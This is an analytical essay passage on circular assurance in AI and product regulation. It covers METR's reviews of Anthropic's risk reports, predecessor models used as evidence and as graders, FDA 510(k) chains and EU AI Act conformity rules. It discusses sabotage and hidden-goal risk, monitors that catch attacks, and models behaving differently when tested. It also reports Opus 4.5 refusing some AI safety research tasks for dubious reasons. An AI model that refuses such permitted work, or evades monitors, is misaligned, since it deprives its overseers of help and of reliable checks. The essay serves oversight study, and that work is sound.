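METR began reviewing this section in March 2026 and published two versions of its review in May. METR (2026) recommends the original, which judges the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

The original and updated reviews differ mainly over one employee. Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly said that the model fell short. The original review treats the phrase "none of the participants" as a significant error because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer directly. The original also makes a minor complaint that the risk report left out the word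 "modest" when describing the improvements staff had to imagine. METR dropped both points from the updated review.

According to both versions, the evidence is inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. One reason is that the survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40%, which is far from very low, would all have chosen that answer.

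The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level at stake, and the table with the most important question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems and the small sample minor on their own. It had more serious doubts about whether staff could judge the matter at all, because its own randomised trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

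The follow-up had a fault similar to the screening problem. Anthropic contacted only the five people who gave positive answers, which were the worrying ones, so any correction could only make the model seem less capable. If one in five answers of each kind rested on a misunderstanding, the follow-up would correct about one mistake and leave about two among the eleven negative answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

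METR also questioned the threshold, because progress might speed up dramatically without full automation if AI carried out all the experiments and engineering while people still chose the direction of research. In August 2026 Anthropic did see signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reports that the company said AI-written code had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

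METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This argument also relies on the absence of bad news, but it isn't circular, because outsiders used the model whether or not Anthropic's survey was right, and many of them would have had reason to publicise such a success. But Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it made its decision, and that evidence can't justify releasing the next model.

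### Later thresholds and a gap in the record

By April 2026 the automated tasks no longer helped, because Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all of them. Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. The company held no follow-up conversations this time, but it suspected that they would have lowered the numbers, as the earlier one-sided follow-up had, and it used this as a reason to discount the new answers.

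The threshold had also changed. A model now met it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. This definition is closer to the danger that concerns Anthropic, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. It also sets a higher bar than doing one entry-level job. The main evidence that Mythos Preview fell short was the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and on how the model performed in daily work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to outsiders.

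Raising a threshold just as models reach it has the same effect as a lenient screening, even though a company can have good reasons for the change. Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report accepts that the company's models may significantly help such attackers but finds that they don't meet the new definition.

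The same report revealed that Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the platforms described earlier, where filters and logging were switched off. This affected about 50,000 people, who generated 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, and suspicious conversations left no record for reviewers. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, so the original confidence may have done no harm, but the lack of recorded misuse had not justified it.

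### Writing the stricter report regardless

Anthropic had partly addressed the screening problem before it released Opus 4.6. With the previous model, Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report to the AI R&D-4 standard for every more capable model. Its stated reason was that compliance should not depend on difficult and subjective judgements about a model's abilities. It had already tried the format in 2025 with Opus 4, although that model hadn't crossed the threshold and the policy didn't require a report (Anthropic, 2025).

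This removes the circle because a finding of low capability no longer exempts a model from the stricter assessment that could turn up evidence against that finding. If the survey was wrong and Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would still have had to examine how the model might sabotage its work and what would stop it. The commitment still has a trigger, since it covers only models more capable than Opus 4.5, but comparing two models is much easier than deciding whether one can replace a researcher.

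The stricter report still relied on the weak evidence, though. Part of its case was that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable of ambitious sabotage, and its main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was the same survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR doubts that such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. It recommends more rigorous tests, which it thinks are still feasible. If a company drops the screening step but reuses its result as a premise, the stricter assessment will always take place but may not reveal much.

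Timing also limited the remedy, because METR received a draft on 11 February, after the model's release, and its objections couldn't affect the decision to release it. The commitment didn't cover the separate danger of automated research, and in the February risk report, limited capability was still a reason to examine that danger less.

### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets providers, the companies that develop AI systems, carry out a screening assessment of their own products. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must show through a conformity assessment that the systems meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

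Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, contains an exception. A system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on decisions. It must also satisfy at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
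- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk.

The provider makes this judgement. Article 6(4) requires it to document its reasons before the system goes on the market, to register the system and to give the documentation to national authorities on request.

Suppose a company sells software that converts job applicants' CVs into a standard format, and classifies the conversion as a narrow procedural task. The software sometimes drops foreign qualifications, so some applicants miss out on interviews. The tests and monitoring required for a high-risk system might have exposed the fault. Without them, recruiters see only the converted CVs, rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected, and the company receives no complaints. It can then cite the lack of complaints as evidence that it classified the software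 correctly.

The written assessment helps, because an inspector can compare the company's reasons with what the software does. Authorities must evaluate a system when they have sufficient reason to think its provider has misclassified it. In the CV example, though, the evidence for that would have come from the skipped tests. Authorities need a way to choose systems for inspection that doesn't depend on complaints, and the public register offers one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the duty to register systems that providers had exempted in this way, while keeping the duty to document the decision. An authority can ask for the documents only if it knows the system exists, and it can't draw a random sample of exempted systems without a list of them.

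## When approval rests on an already approved predecessor

A company can also avoid a full assessment by showing that its new product closely resembles one that already has approval. Regulators accept such comparisons because repeating every test would reveal little if, for example, a manufacturer had changed only the colour of a thermometer's case. The same reasoning can cover a software update, a new size of hip implant or the next version of a language model, although more could have changed in these cases.

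This kind of approval relies on findings that the older product is acceptable and that the newer one is similar enough in the respects that matter. The older product may have gained its own approval in the same way. Suppose a regulator accepts scanner D because it resembles C, C because it resembles B, and B because it resembles A. If A passed a thorough test, D has some support, though each comparison weakens it. If A was on sale before any law required a test, its safety is unknown and has to be assumed, so even three careful comparisons would show only that D is about as safe as A.

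The chain becomes circular if someone defends A by pointing to its descendants. Suppose a hospital asks whether anyone ever tested A, and the manufacturer replies that the regulator has since cleared three scanners of the same design, which it wouldn't have done if the design were dangerous. But the regulator cleared them only because it assumed A was acceptable. The manufacturer would have a much better reply if doctors had used D for five years, compared its images with biopsies and found few errors. Those results would be new evidence about D and, because the scanners are similar, about A as well.

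### Substantial equivalence in US device law

The best-documented chains of this kind are in American medical device regulation. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical data but often doesn't.

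The first predicates had never been assessed. They were devices already on sale when Congress gave the FDA broad powers over devices in 1976. Manufacturers could cite them to get new devices cleared, later manufacturers cited those devices, and so on. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, objected that equivalence to devices nobody had systematically assessed didn't prove safety or effectiveness. It didn't conclude that cleared devices were generally dangerous, but it recommended replacing the 510(k) route with a system designed to assess safety and effectiveness directly.

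A predicate can also turn out to be faulty after a newer device has been authorized on the basis of it. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues identified the predicates of 127 of the devices that had undergone the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 56 (44%) had at least one predicate with a recall of the same class. Comparable devices without such a recall were far less likely to have a recalled predicate. This doesn't prove that the newer devices inherited a fault, because if a type of device often fails, both its older and newer versions will tend to be recalled. But it suggests that a predicate's recall is a good reason to look more closely at the devices authorized on the basis of it. Most recalls don't disqualify a predicate, because manufacturers carry them out voluntarily and the law excludes a predicate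 only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it.

The FDA told the Institute of Medicine that the agency should improve the route rather than abolish it. In 2018 it said it would encourage manufacturers to choose predicates no more than ten years old, and in 2023 it proposed guidance advising them to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The advice on recalls addresses a real weakness. The preference for recent predicates is less useful, because a device cleared last year may rest on a long series of comparisons. This preference ensures that the new device resembles current technology, but it doesn't change the evidence at the start of the chain.

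### The ancestry of AI devices

The problem is more serious for AI, because the first AI device of its kind has no AI predecessor to resemble. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task also changed often from one device to the next. A program that measures an organ and one that looks for tumours in it may both count as image-analysis software, but they can fail in very different ways.

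Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA authorised 168 such devices in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) route. The public summaries identified a main predicate for 155. Some devices shared a predicate, so there were 141 different predicates, of which 91 used AI.

The other nine devices went through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device that have no suitable predicate. A De Novo review examines the device's own risks and benefits, so a chain of later comparisons can start from a direct assessment. But only 4 of the 141 predicates had entered the market this way. The other 137 were 510(k) devices, so nearly every new device was at least two comparisons away from a direct assessment. The predicates had a median age of 2.2 years, and at that pace a chain grows by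 four or five devices in a decade.

Manufacturers have a practical reason to prefer comparison, because review is usually faster. Almarie and colleagues found that the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) device and 372 for a De Novo one. Many 510(k) applications include tests of the new device, which can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the predicate. Outsiders often can't tell how strong that evidence is, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both how often the device detects a disease that is present and how often it correctly finds none. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023 had used the 510(k) route, and that six of the 691 reported a randomised clinical trial.

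*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses deposits in the heart's arteries, points out that clearance does not establish that a device benefits patients or that two current devices give comparable measurements. Two programs could each be equivalent enough to the same predicate to be cleared and still give different measurements for the same patient.

### Opus 4.5's record as evidence for Opus 4.6

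AI developers also compare successive models. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to have dangerous, coherent hidden goals, partly because its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had shown no sign of them. This reasoning, known as the continuity argument, rested on Anthropic's judgment that the two models were similar enough in training and capability to make a dramatic change unlikely, and that it would probably have caught a smaller one.

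The evidence about Opus 4.5 went beyond a comparison with an earlier model. Customers had used it very widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and staff had used it to write code on the company's research systems. Outside researchers had also looked for faults. Anthropic estimates that at any time the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are studying its released models in ways that might expose serious misalignment. Evidence against the model could therefore have come from people who had never seen Anthropic's internal tests, including some who wanted to find it.

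Anthropic also compared how Opus 4.5 behaved before and after release. A model that behaves well only during tests should behave differently after release, at least when it is confident that it is in real use. The company saw no major change. The nearest thing to an exception was a tendency to refuse some AI safety research tasks for dubious reasons. Anthropic's own tests missed this tendency, but the UK AI Security Institute found it before the release. When testers tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme, it wasn't subtle, and Anthropic inferred that a moderately more capable successor would be unlikely to deceive every test.

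The company says the argument can't cover all its future models. It works only if the earlier model had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable, and showed no warning signs despite close attention. Even then, someone who secretly tampered with the training data could change a model's behaviour without making it more capable. The earlier model's record may also be incomplete, as Anthropic's transcripts were when its search missed the January 2026 hacking incident.

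METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report on 12 March, one of the February text and one of a revised version. It had confidential information about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and had measured the length of software task each could complete. In the first review, METR judged the changes in scale and training too significant for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted experimental evidence, such as earlier cases in which similar changes had made little difference to alignment. In the second, it called the changes only "plausibly significant enough" to prevent strong assurance. Both times it classed the disagreement as minor, meaning very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion.

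METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. That evidence is about Opus 4.6 itself, so it doesn't depend on how closely the model resembles Opus 4.5, but it came too late to inform the release decision.

A sequence of models can still be better supported than a sequence of device clearances. Each released model builds up its own record, which the company can use to assess the next one, so the argument needn't rest on the first model. But this depends on small steps between models, which is why Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak and concludes that deployment was in effect serving as the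 safety test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws a more constructive lesson from the same model, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only once staff were using it. It still recommends evaluation before deployment, but would put more weight on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A good record would then support permission for the next stage of use, which could end if the record were bad.

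It can also be hard to measure how much more capable a new model is than its approved predecessor. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model, Model 2. According to thezvi, the company describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If two models both get nearly every question right, their equal scores don't show that they are equally capable, or that the earlier model's record is a good guide to the later one.

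### The predecessor as grader

Opus 4.5 also supported the case for Opus 4.6 by doing some of the assessment. Anthropic argued in part that the environments, or sets of tasks, it used for reinforcement learning were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. It had no precise definition of "narrow" that it could check, so it gave Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to rate each environment from 0 (no concern) to 100. The rating failed to run for a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18.

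METR learned that the failures made up 4% of the environments. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of these and thought they were no more worrying than the rest, which largely satisfied METR. METR still thought the instructions to Opus 4.5 should have asked more explicitly what behaviour each environment's scoring rewarded. An environment can describe a harmless task and still reward a harmful way of doing it, so a rater that focuses on the description might miss the danger.

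Opus 4.5 and earlier models also conducted and scored parts of the alignment audit. Anthropic trusted them mainly because of "dozens of hours of human review of their outputs". Opus 4.5's good behaviour in real deployment gave Anthropic some further assurance, because it made it less likely that the model had subtly sabotaged the evaluations.

The human review can be an anchor, because people can judge the grader's work without assuming that the grader is trustworthy. However, it is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. Suppose reviewers spend 40 hours reading randomly chosen outputs, at five minutes each, for a total of 480. The chance that they see no serious mistakes is below 1% if the grader makes one in every 100 outputs on average, but about 62% if it makes one in every 1,000. A review of this length would therefore probably expose a grader that makes serious mistakes fairly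 often, but not one that fails only in rare and important cases.

Anthropic had tests with known answers for another of Opus 4.5's jobs, running a supervisor that looked for misaligned actions when staff used Claude Code. In a pilot evaluation, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 others. It also caught all five real sessions that researchers had edited to include harmful actions. These results are better evidence of the supervisor's skill than its general good conduct is, although older and weaker models had helped produce many of the examples. They don't directly establish how well Opus 4.5 graded the alignment audit, which was a different task.

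The case for Opus 4.6 therefore relied on Opus 4.5 as a similar model with a good record, as a judge of the training environments, and as a grader in the audit. This reliance isn't circular as long as the grounds for trusting Opus 4.5 don't include Opus 4.6. But the three uses don't provide independent evidence, because a hidden fault in Opus 4.5 could weaken them all. Circularity could also arise within the record of Opus 4.5. If the evidence of its good conduct in internal use came partly from a supervisor that itself ran on Opus 4.5, that part of the record couldn't help show that Opus 4.5 was a trustworthy supervisor. Complaints from outside users, or the lack of them, don't have this weakness.

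### How small differences add up

Risk can build up over a chain of comparisons even if the first product was thoroughly tested and every comparison is accurate. Suppose a regulator accepts a new product whenever its risk is no more than 10% above its predecessor's, and each manufacturer uses the full allowance. After n steps, the risk is 1.1ⁿ times that of the original product, or about 2.6 times after 10 steps and 6.7 times after 20. Each approval allowed an increase of only 10%, and nobody decided that the total increase was acceptable.

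Statisticians call this problem biocreep when it arises in trials that test whether a new drug is "not much worse" than an existing one. Better measurement alone wouldn't solve it, because each product in the example does meet the rule. In practice, the measurements are also poor. Suppose a device harms 1% of patients and its successor harms 1.1%. Researchers would need about 163,000 patients for each device to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A smaller study would often find no significant difference, and a careless reader would take that to mean the devices were equally safe.

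The remedy is to compare every new product with the original as well as its immediate predecessor. In the example, a limit of 10% above the tested product would stop the second step. But the original may become obsolete, and tests designed for it may no longer suit newer products. The regulator then has to assess a newer product fully and use it as the new reference point.

Anthropic faces the same choice in its risk reports, because it intends them to cover some models that don't exist yet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 already extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. The Opus 4.6 report lists circumstances in which its argument might no longer apply without further investigation. One is a model trained on at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes, or with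 pretraining gains equal to a fivefold increase in computing power. Anthropic measures this increase from the previous covered model that it significantly deployed, which need not be Opus 4.6.

Suppose three successive models after Opus 4.6 each have four times as many training episodes as the one before. Each stays under the fivefold limit when compared with its predecessor, but the third has 64 times as many episodes as Opus 4.6, far more than the limit seems meant to allow.

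Other items on the list would probably stop this sequence, because Anthropic tied several of them to Opus 4.6 or to a fixed score:

| What Anthropic watches | When the argument may no longer apply | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of reinforcement learning | At least five times as many episodes | Previous covered model |
| Reasoning ability | A gain of at least three months' progress at the early-2025 pace | Opus 4.6 |
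| Completing a hidden task under monitoring (SHADE-Arena) | A score above 60% | Fixed score; Opus 4.6 reached 18% |
| Results of the alignment audit | Major new findings relevant to sabotage | Findings already discussed for Opus 4.6 |

A model with 64 times the training would very likely reason much better than Opus 4.6, so it would fall outside the argument's scope whatever the size of each step. The company also expects to repeat at least part of the alignment audit and capability assessment for nearly every new model before it is widely used, even internally. It exempts very small adjustments to a model it has already evaluated, if they use less than 5% of that model's fine-tuning compute and it has good reason to expect no substantial change. On a natural reading, the company couldn't use this exemption repeatedly to make a large change, because the second adjustment would start from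 a model that hadn't been evaluated.

METR mostly agreed that the risk from models within this scope would also be low. It wanted to add one more item to the list, covering large-scale use of a Claude model by another major AI developer. That developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, so the risk could rise even if the model didn't change.

### Similar models in the EU code of practice

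The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, lets a developer treat a general-purpose AI model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer makes this judgement separately for each systemic risk, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

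The label removes several duties. For the risk in question, the developer need not arrange independent external evaluations before release or give such evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the label applies to every risk identified for a model, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates it would otherwise send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. It need not publish a summary of its report on the model either. It must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office the full report, with reasons why the comparison is justified.

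To use the label, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- On up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

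The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the last two.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the purpose using the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, full outside testing of each would add less. This comparison is sensible because it applies a finding about a stronger model to weaker ones. It is less convincing for risks that depend more on a model's tendencies than on its abilities, since a smaller model's safeguards may be easier to bypass through prompting. The developer can rely on not knowing of any such difference, yet it no longer has to invite the outside evaluators who might have found one.

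A model can serve as the reference if the developer has completed the code's full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. It can also qualify without that assessment if it was on the market before the chapter was published. In both cases, the developer must have enough information about the model, which the code assumes for a developer's own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore become the standard for a newer one because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, as the first 510(k) predicates did for newer devices.

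The consequences are more limited than in device law, however. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference only for models that are about as capable or less so, and the most capable models are now well beyond that level. The exception matters mainly for smaller or cheaper models. Developers had also tested some of the older models extensively, though not according to the code.

The code is less clear about whether a model judged similarly safe to a reference model can itself serve as a reference. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, treats B as similarly safe to A, and then wants to use B as the reference for C. The code requires a reference model released after the code's publication to have completed the full assessment, but it describes a similarly safe model as one for which parts of that assessment may have been "exempted and/or reduced". Together, these passages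 suggest that B can't be a reference for C, and that the developer must compare C with A. This would prevent the minor increases that the code lets developers disregard from adding up over successive models. But the code doesn't expressly forbid using B, and a developer might argue that B completed everything the code required of it.

Under the code, a reference model can lose its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for the newer model or to carry out everything it had skipped. Device law has no general equivalent for a device whose predicate is recalled. Six months is a long time if the evidence points to a fault that the newer model probably shares. The developer would then have reason to doubt the newer model immediately, and the code separately requires it to update its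 report once serious doubts arise about whether the model's risks are acceptable.

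## How law turns one assessment into proof for the next

Under the EU code of practice, a developer's comparison with an older model can release the developer from some later duties. Product law often goes further and specifies in advance what an earlier finding proves. For example, if a company shows that it followed a published standard, the law can treat its product as meeting a safety requirement. This avoids repeated work, but it also means a certificate can stay legally valid after the evidence behind it no longer holds.

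### Four ways to carry a finding forward

A presumption of conformity treats a requirement as met once a given standard or certificate is in place, unless someone shows otherwise. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the EU's AI Act with the changes of July 2026. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet every requirement the standard covers. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. The presumption begins when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard.

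A national authority can overturn the presumption by showing that the company didn't follow the standard, or that the system breaks the requirement even though the company did. In the second case the standard may be at fault, and a Member State or the European Parliament can ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw it. The presumption becomes circular if the only evidence for the standard comes from products that have already benefited from the presumption. For example, if the Commission checked whether a standard works by counting how many certified products comply with the Act, all of them would appear to comply, because they earned their certificates by following the standard.

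Deemed compliance leaves a challenger less room, because the law treats the conclusion as true whenever certain conditions hold, and only those conditions are open to dispute. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a rule of this kind to Article 42 of the European Union's AI Act. An AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A challenger has to show that one of the conditions is not met, for example because the manufacturer's declaration does not address attacks that corrupt training data.

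The manufacturer writes that declaration, and Article 47 calls for a single declaration where several EU laws require one. The declaration could also become circular if its section on AI cites its section on cybersecurity as proof, and the cybersecurity section cites the AI section.

A company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions submits a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow tacit approval. A later assessor who sees that the plan was approved may wrongly assume that somebody examined it.

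Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's finding as if it were its own. For example, the AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. (These are different from the isolated computing environments described earlier, which are also called sandboxes.) Taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. An authority that disagrees with another's finding usually bears the burden of objecting, often within a time limit. When one country authorises a system in an emergency before its assessment is complete, the others have 15 days to object. If none does, the authorisation counts as justified. A circle forms if two authorities each accept a product only because the other has.

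Delegated assessment lets the authority with the legal power pass the work to someone else, as the FAA did with Boeing's employees. Article 75 now makes the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, an assessment organisation that a Member State has designated under the Act, and can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly. A challenger can overturn the result only by showing a fault in the body's work or in the system, which is hard for anyone who sees only the certificate. The arrangement becomes circular if the Commission trusts the body because of its certificates and trusts those certificates because the body issued them.

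### What a harmonised standard lets a company skip

Article 43 decides who carries out the conformity assessment. It sets up three main routes:

- For biometric systems, a provider that has applied harmonised standards can choose between assessing itself and using a notified body. If no standard exists, or the provider has applied only part of it, a notified body is compulsory.
- For the other listed uses, such as recruitment, the provider assesses itself.
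- For products already covered by certain EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the provider follows the procedure in those laws, with the AI requirements added. If the procedure lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess themselves, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements.

On the biometric route, a standard therefore gives the provider a presumption of conformity and also removes the outside assessor who might have found that presumption undeserved. Suppose a standard requires error rates for each age group, and a company misreads it and reports only an average. The company believes it has applied the whole standard, so, as in the screening problem, it assesses itself and never shows its file to a notified body. A market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, could still find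 the mistake, but it would need a reason to look.

The presumption is also only as informative as the standard. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. If an AI standard requires a company to document how it measures accuracy but sets no minimum, a very inaccurate system can conform.

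Under the proposed remedy, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without access to its inner workings. Anyone can confirm or refute the certificate by repeating the test against the same limits, so a challenger would know exactly what to show. However, the method doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and its assumption about how the system's confidence scores vary doesn't always hold.

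### Who vouches for the notified body

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body must not do consultancy that could compromise its judgement. But providers normally choose their notified body, so a strict body may lose customers.

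As an exception, the article allows a body to use a high-risk system it has assessed if it needs that system for its own operations. This exception could matter more as assessors adopt AI. Suppose the system helps staff review technical files, including the file for its own next version. The body would have no financial tie to the provider, but its finding would rely on the product under review.

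The body's competence can also be presumed. Under Article 32, a body that meets the harmonised standards for assessment bodies is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 31 as far as those standards cover them. Other Member States and the Commission have two weeks to object to a body's designation if its application includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if they have to consider the underlying documents instead. Accreditation also reduces the evidence the body has to send.

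If doubts about a notified body arise later, Article 37 requires the Commission to investigate where necessary, and the Commission can withdraw the designation if the Member State fails to act. The national authority must then assess how the withdrawal affects certificates the body has already issued and have any unduly issued ones suspended or withdrawn. Others can remain valid for nine months if an authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them and reassesses them. This resembles Doyle's rule for beliefs that lose a justification, because a certificate survives only if it gains support that doesn't depend on the discredited body, although the Act allows time to obtain part of that support.

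### One system from sandbox to market

Suppose that in 2028 a company develops software that infers callers' emotions from their voices, using its own general-purpose model. The Act classes emotion recognition with biometric systems. Because the company made both the model and the software, the AI Office supervises it, and the company enters a sandbox the office has set up. In the trial, people check the software's results on 1,000 calls. The software makes few mistakes, but hardly any of the callers are over 70.

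The office describes the trial in an exit report. Under Article 57, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take such reports "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. This is weaker than a presumption, because nobody has to disprove the report and an assessor who thinks the trial was too small can give it little weight. The wording still favours the company, since the article gives no matching instruction about unfavourable results.

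The company has applied only part of the standard on accuracy, so it needs a notified body. After a successful assessment, the company sells the software to a public benefits agency. The table shows where each later assessor can rely on earlier work.

| Later assessor | Earlier finding | What it need not repeat | What it should still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Exit report from the sandbox | Some of the trial, within reason | Whether the trial matched the intended use |
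| Notified body | Use of harmonised standards | Whether the standard is enough for the requirement | Whether the company followed it, and everything it leaves out |
| Notified body | Declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act | A separate finding on cybersecurity | Whether the legal conditions hold |
| Authorities in other EU countries | Certificate and CE marking, the sign of conformity | The assessment before sale | Signs of danger or non-compliance |
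| Benefits agency | The company's own impact assessment | Analysis of similar uses | How its own callers and decisions differ |

Suppose the software often labels older people as angry when they aren't. The exit report doesn't mention this error because the trial included too few older callers to reveal it. The notified body reads the favourable report and tests accuracy less thoroughly than it otherwise would. The agency must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but Article 27 lets it rely on the company's assessment in similar cases. None of these organisations has tested the software on enough older people, even though all of them have followed the rules.

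So far this is a chain of reliance with a gap near the start. It becomes circular if the company later defends its impact assessment by noting that a public agency reached the same conclusion. The agency's own records could break the circle if, for instance, staff had listened to a random sample of calls and compared their judgements with the software's.

In this example, the AI Office runs the sandbox, writes the exit report, is responsible for the assessment that must take the report into account, and supervises the software after sale. The notified body that does the assessment on the Commission's behalf might hesitate to contradict the office. Annex VII, which sets out the assessment procedure, provides some protection by requiring the body to carry out its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.

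Better sandbox tests would also help. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, propose automated assessments in which a public office supplies the test and the developer supplies only the system. The developer would know the test's purpose but not its data. They suggest the results could support both exit reports and notified bodies' certificates. A later assessor could reasonably use those results as new evidence without trusting the company's account.

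### Who accredits the accreditors

A notified body's accreditation certificate comes from a national accreditation body, usually the only one in its country. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 requires national accreditation bodies to submit to evaluation by their counterparts in other countries, through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation. A body that passes is legally presumed to meet the requirements for accreditation bodies, and authorities throughout the EU must then accept its certificates and those of the organisations it has accredited. Two associations, ILAC, which covers laboratories, and IAF, which mainly covers certification bodies, built worldwide arrangements on the same principle.

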